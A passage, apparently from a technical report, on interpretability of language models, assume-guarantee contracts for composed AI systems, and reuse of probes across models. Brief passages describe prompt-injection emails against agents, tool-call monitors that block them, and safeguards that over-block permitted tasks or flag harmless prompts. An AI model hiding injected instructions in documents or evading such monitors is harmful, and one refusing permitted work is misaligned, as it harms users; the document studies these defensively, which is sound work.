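To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, calculate the difference $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors the network uses to normalise its activity, at their values from the original run. Each added constant appears as an error node in the graph that shows how features influence one another.

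With the error nodes in place, the local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. A useless transcoder with large error nodes would match it just as well, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The error nodes are also constants fixed for that prompt, so they stop being correct when the input changes. Suppose a block outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 9, so the error node adds 1. After a change to the prompt, the block would output 6 and the transcoder 7. The error node still adds 1, which gives 8, further from the correct 6 than the transcoder's 7.

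An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace what caused it. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find what triggered the refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them, the completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's importance to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through non-error nodes. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

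The replacement score is lower because a route has to avoid error nodes at every step. If 80% of the influence at each step is explained, then only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ of the influence along three-step routes is explained at every step. An auditor who can explain most of each component's inputs may therefore still be unable to trace about half of the influence through the whole system. Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because they shorten the routes.

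### The same output by a different route

The graphs do contain real information about the network. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one group of features working out the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, getting only the last digit wrong. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real network.

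The researchers made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects differed most, and they matched less well for the larger transcoders, even though these reconstructed the individual blocks more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this comes from their treatment of normalisation.

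A cross-layer transcoder can also give the right output through steps that the network does not take. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which the usual penalty on active features encouraged. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related problem when they trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, so two teams could explain the same block very differently.

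The graphs also do not explain attention patterns, which they treat as given. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Attention connects the positions in a text, so an explanation that takes these connections for granted can miss the part of the process that people are asking about.

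### Right answers and wrong answers

Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that they propose is responsible for a behaviour. To test it, they keep the circuit running and replace everything outside it with stand-in values, such as averages over other prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues asked whether circuits also reproduce the full model's mistakes.

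One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. With averages as stand-in values, a hand-built circuit and three found by automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. Picking between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors. The circuits mostly gave the right answer where the model did not, so they describe how to do the task better than they describe what the model does.

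The size of the gap varied between tasks:

| Task and model | Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | Hand-built, 26 attention heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Next item in a code description, four-layer model | Hand-built, 8 attention heads | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Next item in a code description, four-layer model | Automated, 500 connections | 65.6% | 69.4% |
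| Difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B | Automated, 1% of connections | 80.3% | 54.4% |

Part of the gap may arise because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had reached by equally narrow margins. This shrank or removed several of the gaps on science questions. On the name task, however, the hand-built circuit still matched 94.9 percent of the model's right answers and 14.8 percent of its wrong ones. An overall score can easily hide this difference because errors are rare, and the circuit agrees with the model on almost 99 percent of all name-task prompts.

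The researchers then looked for what the hand-built circuit had left out. They restored 63 combinations of an attention head (one of the units that make up attention) and a position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on the model's errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on its correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to a median of 29 percent.

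Many of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information with information from a version of the sentence about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object should not affect who receives it, so a circuit designed around the logic of the task did not include it. The restored heads mainly changed the signals that the original heads received. Feeding just one of these changed signals into the original circuit produced the model's wrong answer in 120 of the 137 cases, so the researchers who built the circuit by hand had identified parts that matter but tested them with the wrong inputs.

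People usually ask for an explanation after something has gone wrong, and a circuit that turns errors into correct answers is least useful in those cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing errors is only a minimum requirement, because a circuit could reach the same wrong answer in a different way. Their detailed analysis covers one circuit in a small, old model, and other circuits may have different gaps.

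Checking a circuit on more examples does not fully solve the problem either. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found that circuits for image models, if tested only on a sample of inputs, could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. They use mathematical verification to guarantee that a circuit matches the network over a whole range of inputs, but their experiments cover only small, standard vision models.

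### A network inside a larger system

In each of these failures, a single team held every weight and every explanation, yet combining good explanations of the parts did not reliably give a good explanation of the network. The failures do not show that the task is impossible. The narrow memory test came close to full agreement, and 63 additions recovered most of the missing errors. In both cases, though, the researchers could judge the combined explanation only by comparing it with the complete network.

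Ayonrinde and Jaburi include "model-level" in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. A perfect account at that level would explain how a language model chooses each token given the preceding text. A product built on the model may also search the web, run a calculator and have another model check a draft. If the search returns an outdated page and the model summarises it accurately, the account of the model explains the summary but not why the search engine chose that page. In the notation for the hiring tool, the account covers the component's function $h$, while the user experiences $f$.

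The other components also determine which inputs the network receives. Researchers might test their explanation of a model on ordinary prose, but a search tool might then supply tables, fragments of code or badly scanned documents. The scrambled malware request shows how little a feature graph may reveal on unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning may also stop the tools from working, but even with the weights unchanged, an explanation is reliable only for the kinds of input on which somebody has checked it. The team that made the explanation may not know what inputs the rest of the product will send.

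## Contracts between components and the assumptions they rest on

Engineers who build cars and aircraft also depend on other companies' parts, which someone else has checked under conditions that may differ from their own. One way they deal with this is to have each supplier state those conditions alongside its promise about the part, in a technical specification called a contract. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) presents contracts as a response to the trouble companies have in combining subsystems from many manufacturers, and cites recalls in the car and avionics industries as evidence of that trouble. Software developers have a related practice, design by contract, in which the author of a function states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards.

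### Assumptions, guarantees and how they combine

Formally, a contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a complete record of what went into a component and what came out. $A$ contains the behaviours in which the surroundings meet the stated conditions, and $G$ contains those in which the component does what its owner promises. If $M$ is the set of behaviours a component can show, it meets the contract when

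$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

where the bar means "everything outside". The owner promises $G$ wherever $A$ holds and promises nothing elsewhere.

Suppose the owner of the hiring tool's extractor promises that at most 1 percent of fields will be wrong on typed English résumés. The scoring model's owner assumes that at most 2 percent of fields are wrong, and promises an estimate within five points of what an experienced recruiter would give. We can write these contracts as $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$.

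A buyer can use contracts to check whether one component can safely replace another. A contract refines an older one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, meaning its $A$ is at least as large and its $G$ at least as small. A rival extractor that gets at most half a percent of fields wrong on typed résumés in English or French can replace the old one. A rival that gets a tenth of a percent wrong, but guarantees this only for single-column résumés, cannot, because it assumes more about its input.

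The rule for joining two components is simplest if each owner first adds to $G$ everything outside $A$. Engineers call such a contract saturated, and exactly the same components meet it as before. The theory that Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, brought together, and that *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* had begun to set out in 2007, then gives the joint contract as

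$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{G_1 \cap G_2}.$$

The joint guarantee is that both components keep their promises. The joint assumption is $A_1 \cap A_2$ plus every behaviour in which a component breaks its promise. With $A_1 \cap A_2$ alone, the employer would have to make sure that the records reaching the scoring model are accurate, which the extractor's owner has already promised. The added behaviours remove this duplication, and including them does no harm because they never occur while both owners keep their contracts. The employer then only has to ensure that the résumés are typed and in English. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the joint contract as the strongest one that the assembled system meets if each component meets its own, and *A Mechanically Verified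 Theory of Contracts* (2021) contains a computer-checked version of the same rule.

Suppose a handwritten résumé arrives and the extractor gets 30 percent of the fields wrong. The scoring model then receives a record far outside its own assumption and returns a worthless estimate. Both firms have still honoured their contracts, because the extractor's contract covers only typed résumés and the scoring model's covers only records that meet its assumption. The contracts therefore guarantee the applicant nothing in this case. In the formula, this behaviour lies inside $G_1 \cap G_2$ but outside $A$.

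The two-column CV is a harder case because it is typed and in English, so it meets the extractor's stated assumption. The owner could object that the extractor receives only plain text from the text-recognition service, not the résumé itself, and needs that text in reading order. Neither contract includes that condition. The algebra combines only stated assumptions and cannot identify missing ones.

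The reverse calculation helps when buying a missing part. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) includes an operation called the quotient, which derives the missing part's contract from the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the parts already in place. If the employer also wanted to accept handwritten résumés, the quotient would describe a component that turns handwriting into text for which the extractor's promise still holds.

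A joint contract specifies when the employer can rely on the tool, but it doesn't explain individual estimates, such as why an applicant scored 40. Unlike the propagated attributions in the loan example, it follows logically from the contracts of the parts. Spera's theorem that two safe agents can be unsafe together doesn't count against the rule, because the theorem's definition of "safe" includes no assumption about what the other agent can do.

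### Promises that depend on each other

Joining contracts takes more care when each owner assumes what the other promises. Suppose the scoring firm compiles a list of recognised job titles from the records it has received and sends it to the extractor's owner. The extractor's owner promises correct titles if the list is correct, and the scoring firm promises a correct list if the titles are correct.

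| Titles | List | Extractor's contract | Scoring firm's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Kept | Kept |
| Correct | Wrong | Kept | Broken |
| Wrong | Correct | Broken | Kept |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept | Kept |

Both firms can be wrong without either breaking its contract, as the bottom row shows, so we can't argue that the titles are correct because the list is and that the list is correct because the titles are. The composition rule avoids this circular argument. The joint guarantee covers the top and bottom rows, where both contracts are kept, and the joint assumption covers every row except the bottom one. The two firms can therefore promise correct titles and a correct list only if somebody else makes sure that at least one of the two is correct.

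Circular promises can be sound if they refer to different times. For example, today's titles might be correct whenever yesterday's list was, and today's list correct whenever today's titles are. If someone has checked the starting list by hand, the titles and the list are correct on the first day, then on the second, and so on. Without that check, the argument doesn't show that the titles or the list are correct on any day.

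### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software inherited from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch, and its results were useful only before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that Ariane 5 did not share. During that time it converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the value became too large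 and the conversion caused an error. The programmers had protected comparable conversions in the same place in the code against such errors, but not this one.

The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required. The rocket carried two identical units, and both failed within about one data cycle of each other. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, describes normal behaviour for the first 36 seconds, then the simultaneous failure of both systems.

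Seen as a contract, the conversion assumed that the horizontal value would stay within the 16-bit range. Ariane 4's trajectory met this assumption, and the code worked. Reusing it safely required checking that Ariane 5's trajectory met it too. According to BTW Media's account of the report, the specification of the inertial system left out the Ariane 5 trajectory data, and the closed-loop tests, in which the rocket's systems react to a simulated flight, used simulated inertial outputs in place of the real units. With the trajectory data missing, a reader comparing documents would have seen no conflict. The tests could not reveal one either, because the faulty code never ran. The investigators later reproduced the failure by simulation, which suggests that running the real software on the new trajectory would have exposed it before launch.

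The second unit was a copy of the first, so it relied on the same assumption and gave no protection. The same problem arises when an AI product uses one copy of a language model to check another.

### Contracts that hold most of the time

The assumption behind Ariane's conversion can be written in one line once someone has thought of it. Assumptions about learned components are much harder to write down. For example, assuming that an extractor will receive "typed English résumés" leaves open what happens when one contains French school names, a table of skills or a photograph. The extractor's owner actually relies on new résumés resembling the ones in its tests, which nobody can check by looking at one résumé.

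The guarantees are also statistical. Few résumés have a hundred fields, so a guarantee that at most 1 percent of fields are wrong can only apply to a batch. Suppose one résumé in a hundred is handwritten, and the extractor gets 30 percent of the fields wrong on those and 1 percent wrong on the rest. The error rate for the batch is $0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 30\% = 1.29\%$, well within the 2 percent that the scoring model's owner assumes. The rate exceeds 2 percent only when more than about 3.4 percent of the résumés are handwritten. Below that share, people who write by hand receive bad estimates even though the batch meets the assumption.

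*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* adapted the theory to probabilities in 2008. The basic arithmetic is easy. Suppose that a chain has twenty components and that each contract holds in 99 percent of cases. In any case where all twenty hold and the outside conditions are right, each guarantee supplies the next component's assumption, so the guarantee for the whole chain holds too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the classical limits on how often this happens. If contract $i$ holds with probability $p_i$ and there are $m$ contracts, then

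$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If twenty contracts each hold 99 percent of the time, the lower limit on how often they all hold is $19.8 - 19 = 0.80$. This limit applies when no two contracts fail on the same case. If the failures are independent, all the contracts hold about 82 percent of the time ($0.99^{20}$), and if they all fail on the same cases, 99 percent of the time. The lower limit falls quickly as components get worse. At 95 percent each, it is zero, and independent contracts would all hold about 36 percent of the time.

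Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how independent failures are. Two language-model agents worked in turn on 6,000 invented retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code, not a model, checked whether each had met its contract. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the first failed on 39.4 percent of the tasks and the second on 37.2 percent. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6 percent of the tasks. Both actually failed on 36.3 percent, which is 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent passing its mistakes to the second, but copies that never saw each other's output also mostly failed on the same tasks. Replacing the second agent with a different model reduced the overlap, and whether the new model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

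The effect of shared failures depends on how the agents are connected. In a chain where both must succeed, shared failures help, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. Here both agents succeeded on 59.7 percent of tasks, against the 38 percent that multiplying their success rates would predict. For a backup, where one success is enough, shared failures are harmful. At the measured rates, a second copy would reduce the failure rate only from 39.4 to 36.3 percent. The models were small and failed often, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, but the direction of the effect matches what happened to Ariane's two units.

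Knowing how pairs of components fail is still not enough to predict how often the whole system succeeds. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60 percent of the time, where every pair succeeds together about 46.5 percent of the time. All three may then succeed together anywhere between 33 and 46.5 percent of the time, depending on a joint effect that can't be seen in any pair. They propose measuring how often larger groups succeed together and calculating the lowest success rate for the whole system that fits the measurements. With four components, measuring only pairs gave a minimum of about 25 percent, and adding groups of three raised it to 41 percent. The firms could do this without running the whole system, but they would have to run their components on the same cases and compare results.

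A mistake in a 2026 paper shows how easily shared failures can spoil the arithmetic. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that safe agents need three separately certified layers. For a care robot, one layer checks the plan against the user's instructions and the rules, another checks that the building is in a state the robot has approval to work in, and the last controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. One of their formulas for the minimum chance that all three hold is

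$$p_U + p_O + p_F - 2 + \sum_{i<j} P(F_i \cap F_j),$$

where $F_i$ is the failure of layer $i$. It adds back the cases in which two layers fail together but does not subtract those in which all three do. If the layers depend on one language model and all fail on the same 1 percent of cases, the formula gives $2.97 - 2 + 0.03 = 1$, or perfect safety, when the true figure is 99 percent. Their simpler formula, without the sum, is correct and gives 97 percent. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

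Bensalem and colleagues also address the problem in the handwritten résumé example, where a broken assumption leaves no guarantee at all. They propose contracts that weaken gradually, so that if 3 percent of the fields were wrong, the estimate might be guaranteed to within eight points instead of five. This works where there is a natural measure of how badly an assumption has failed. They acknowledge that nobody has such a measure for the meaning of text, and the assumptions of language models are mostly about text.

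### Contracts for language-model agents

Recent work on agents differs widely in what a contract specifies. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) puts conditions around a single call to a model. If the output fails a check, the program sends the error message back to the model and asks it to try again, up to a set limit. After that, the program can return the unverified output so that the system keeps running. A downstream component that relies on the contract may therefore receive output that does not meet it. The paper contains no test results and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

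*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) covers contracts for whole tasks. An agent can reach a good result by many routes, so the contract describes a class of acceptable outcomes, which includes a justified refusal to answer and a handover to a person. It also records the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must consult. *Agent Contracts* (2026) covers limits on spending and time. When an agent delegates work, the total of the budgets it hands out must fit within its own. Budgets are among the few properties of agents that combine by simple addition, and the paper reports that agents complied with this limit in every delegation test.

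For promises about behaviour, Bhardwaj and colleagues require four things before two agents' contracts can combine:

- the first agent's outputs are of a type the second accepts,
- the first agent's guarantees, together with the conditions on the handover, imply the second's assumptions,
- the first agent has no permission that the second agent's rules forbid, and
- if the first agent recovers from a minor violation, the state it leaves behind still meets the second's assumptions.

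These conditions are enough when contracts always hold. Multiplying probabilities also requires independence, which their experiment contradicts.

Contracts have mostly been tested in practice on one agent at a time. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) translate written rules, such as "no refund before approval", into small automatic monitors that read an agent's tool calls and can block one before it runs. Their system, ContrAgent, distinguishes failures of the assumption from failures of the guarantee. In the hiring tool, such a monitor could flag a handwritten résumé that breaks the extractor's assumption, and the employer could have a person read it instead of rejecting the applicant.

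They tried it on customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Another language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The result is strong for this kind of task, but the benchmark supplies its procedures as explicit conditions, and the researchers built the monitors from those same procedures. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of its software. On a different benchmark, where attackers hide instructions in emails and other documents, the monitors cut the attack success rate from 18 to 5.3 percent. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, so the monitors, which check only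 tool calls, had nothing to block. Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately and describe their work as a first step towards combining them.

Changing the model underneath an agent can also break a contract. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect conditions attached to what their tools return, such as a code that expires and must be sent back exactly as received. On its 33 tasks, successive versions of GPT complied 23, 71, 49 and then 75 percent of the time. The drop from 71 to 49 percent means the newer version did not refine the older one in the sense above, even if it was better at most other things. A firm that had tested its product on the older version would have had to retest it on the newer one.

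### The specification and the world

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers the most ambitious guarantee so far. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before every tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to these terms in every case that the contract's model of the tools allows. A sealed program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. When an email tells the agent to send the passport somewhere else, no valid proof exists, so the call does not run.

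The researchers prove that the terms hold for any agent, including a malicious one, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent is like. This removes the assumptions about the learned component that made the extractor's contract so hard to write. The family must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. If the booking tool's description says that prices include all fees and a hotel adds a city tax at the desk, the family goes over budget even though every proof is valid.

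The gap is clearer with the hotel rating, because no formula can decide whether a hotel is good. The parties instead choose a language model and a prompt when they sign, and treat the model's rating as correct. The proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7. Whether the family will like the hotel depends on the model that rated it, a learned component with unstated assumptions of its own. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract.

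The choice of rules can matter as much as their enforcement. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded customer-service conversations and compared the agents' outcomes with how well they followed procedure. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, an early-2025 model, reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field, but never did so without breaking at least one rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, a ban on messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A customer would hardly notice this, but an auditor who saw only the number of violations might conclude that the agent was unfit for use. The monitors also left out every rule that depends on facts in the company's database, because nobody can check those from the tool calls alone.

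### Safety cases written by several teams

Contracts specify what a component will do but usually leave out the reasons to believe it. A safety case includes both, in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in fields such as rail, nuclear power and defence have long used safety cases. In a modular safety case, teams write separate parts of the argument, called modules, and can rely on conclusions defended in each other's modules. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has separate symbols for a goal that another module supports and for the context in which a claim is meant to hold.

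This applies assume-guarantee reasoning to documents. The employer might claim that the hiring tool does not reject qualified people because of how their résumé looks. It would support this with the extractor's module, which contains the claim that at most 1 percent of fields are wrong, the context for that claim (typed English résumés) and the tests behind the figure. The scoring model's module would start from that claim. A reviewer can read both modules and check that each context fits the claim it depends on. If the extractor's owner releases a new version with a contract that refines the old one, the reviewer can recheck only the extractor's module.

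The modules contain reasons, so they are closer to a composed explanation than a contract is, but they are also harder to check. Two teams may mean different things by "typed résumé", and because the modules are written in prose, someone has to understand both well enough to notice the mismatch. A supplier may also be unwilling to show its evidence, so the employer can cite the conclusion but not examine the evidence behind it. A module for the inertial system that gave Ariane 4's trajectory as its context would have shown the assumption to the engineers who reused the system in Ariane 5. But a module that omitted the trajectory, as the real specification omitted Ariane 5's, would probably have passed the same review.

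## How far understanding a foundation model covers the systems built on it

Contracts and safety cases take a lot of work, partly because somebody has to write and check one for each component. There would be less work if many components were altered copies of the same few models. Suppose the firms that own the hiring tool's extractor and scoring model both fine-tuned the same foundation model on their own data. A research team that explained the foundation model well would already have explained much of both components, and much of every other product built on it.

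This hopeful argument assumes that most systems in use are built on a small number of models, and that findings about those models stay true of the systems built on them.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The fullest records of which models were built from which others come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models there and linked models to the ones they were made from. Developers can fine-tune a model, quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware), train a small add-on called an adapter, or merge the weights of several models into one.

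One of the smaller family trees, with 147 models in five generations, starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The original model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantised copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of those five have children.

Downloads are concentrated on a small share of the site's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. But the concentration has weakened. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 has grown from about 20 percent to more than 50 percent, even when downloads of altered models are credited to the maker of the original. That figure covers only downloads within a year of a model's release. The data also leave out closed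 models, which customers can use only through the maker's service, so we can't tell from them how many products are built on those models.

Laufer and colleagues then compared the labels that developers attach to models, such as licence, languages and task, to see how closely models resemble their relatives. Members of a family had more in common than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child altered 10 of 100 traits at random, it would differ from its parent in 10 and from a sibling in about 19. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction.

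Many children changed in similar ways. They typically supported fewer languages than their parents but kept English, and their licences tended to be more permissive. In 23 percent of parent-child pairs, the child had a different task from the parent. A team that wants its findings to cover a family might therefore learn more from a typical child than from the ancestor. However, these comparisons rely on labels written by developers, and models with identical labels may behave differently.

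Developers also describe their models in documents called model cards. When a parent and its child both have one, the parent's is on average about twice as long. About 30 percent of the descendants' cards contain wording such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software that developers use for fine-tuning and making adapters. A short card would be enough if it stated exactly what the developer had changed and linked to the parent's card, but a card filled in from a template can't include results from tests that the developer never ran. Developers have also become less open about training data. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

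### Reusing a dictionary of features

Researchers can test whether findings carry over by building a tool on one model and using it unchanged on a model derived from it. Many of these tests concern instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows requests. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features.

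*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises earlier results. Kissane and colleagues replaced the activity in a chat model's layer with a dictionary's reconstruction of it and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85 percent, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01 percent. But for Gemma v1 2B, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly. Galichin and colleagues found reconstructions 7 to 8 percent worse in three other model families. The base model's features still mattered in the chat models but were active in different patterns.

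The fit can also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps. In five of the six layers they tested, dictionaries from the base model and the instruction-tuned model worked almost equally well on the instruction-tuned model. In the deepest, layer 27, the base model's dictionary damaged predictions much more than the instruction-tuned model's did, especially while the model was responding to instructions.

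A dictionary's features may activate differently even when the activity of the layer they describe has hardly changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on single tasks and compared them with the original. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the activity at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original's, but the similarity between the feature activities was only 0.557.

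This is possible because a feature counts as active only above a threshold. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning changes the signals that reach them from $(1.1, 0.9)$ to $(0.9, 1.1)$. The cosine similarity between these two lists is about 0.98, but applying the threshold turns them into $(1.1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.1)$, which have a similarity of 0. Someone who reads only the active features would explain the two models in entirely different terms. Chopra tested one small model and did not measure whether people would draw different conclusions from the features.

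Refitting the dictionary to the descendant may not fully solve the problem. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models over several generations, each trained on text the previous one wrote. Dictionaries from before this process fitted each generation worse than the last, and training them further removed most of the reconstruction error. But in the Pythia models, the few most useful features were still worse at sorting texts than before, although all the features together were not, so the information was still there. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that old explanations of individual features still hold. The study trained each line of models only once, so the size of the effect could vary in other runs.

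### Reusing a probe

A linear probe is a simpler tool that predicts something about the input from a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned model. The other was a distilled model, made by fine-tuning the base on text from a stronger model, here 800,000 samples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

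The training prompts came from XSTest, a set in which harmless requests contain alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with one about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training.

In the successors, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the measure of ranking used in the consumer-credit test, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The rotation had little effect because the old probes still detect most of the gap between the two groups. If the average gap is 10 units and its direction turns by 35 degrees, the old probe still measures $10 \times \cos 35^\circ \approx 8.2$ units. In the distilled models, the probes kept between 88 and 98 percent of the separation, more than this calculation predicts.

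AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor also needs a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. The old cut-off may be wrong for the new model even if the order is unchanged, so an auditor who reuses a probe should recheck the cut-off.

The probes also had a weakness that auditors would inherit by reusing them. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the AUC again changed little between models, but the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Their advantage over a text-only classifier was also smaller on these sources, in some cases only 0.03 in AUC. The probes were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful. Researchers may mislabel a signal that a base model shares with its descendants, and a probe's successful transfer between those models would not reveal the mistake.

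### Matching models that share no ancestor

Some tools built in one model also work in an unrelated model if researchers first learn how the two models' internal activity corresponds. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 chat models from five families (110 ordered pairs). For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activity from the other's. They then used the map to transfer a tool from the first model to the second.

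One of their tools scores possible answers to a multiple-choice question. It is the average activity for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, and it selects the candidate whose activity lies furthest in that direction. To measure success, they calculated the recovery

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the second model's accuracy without a tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ its accuracy with a tool built on its own activity, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ its accuracy with the borrowed tool. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answers 52 percent of the questions in ARC, a school science test, correctly without a tool and 78 percent with its own. A recovery of 16 percent would bring it to about 56 percent, and a recovery of 88 percent to about 75.

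The results depended mainly on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. The table also includes a tool that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The target models' own versions of that tool were right 89.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on film reviews |
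|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
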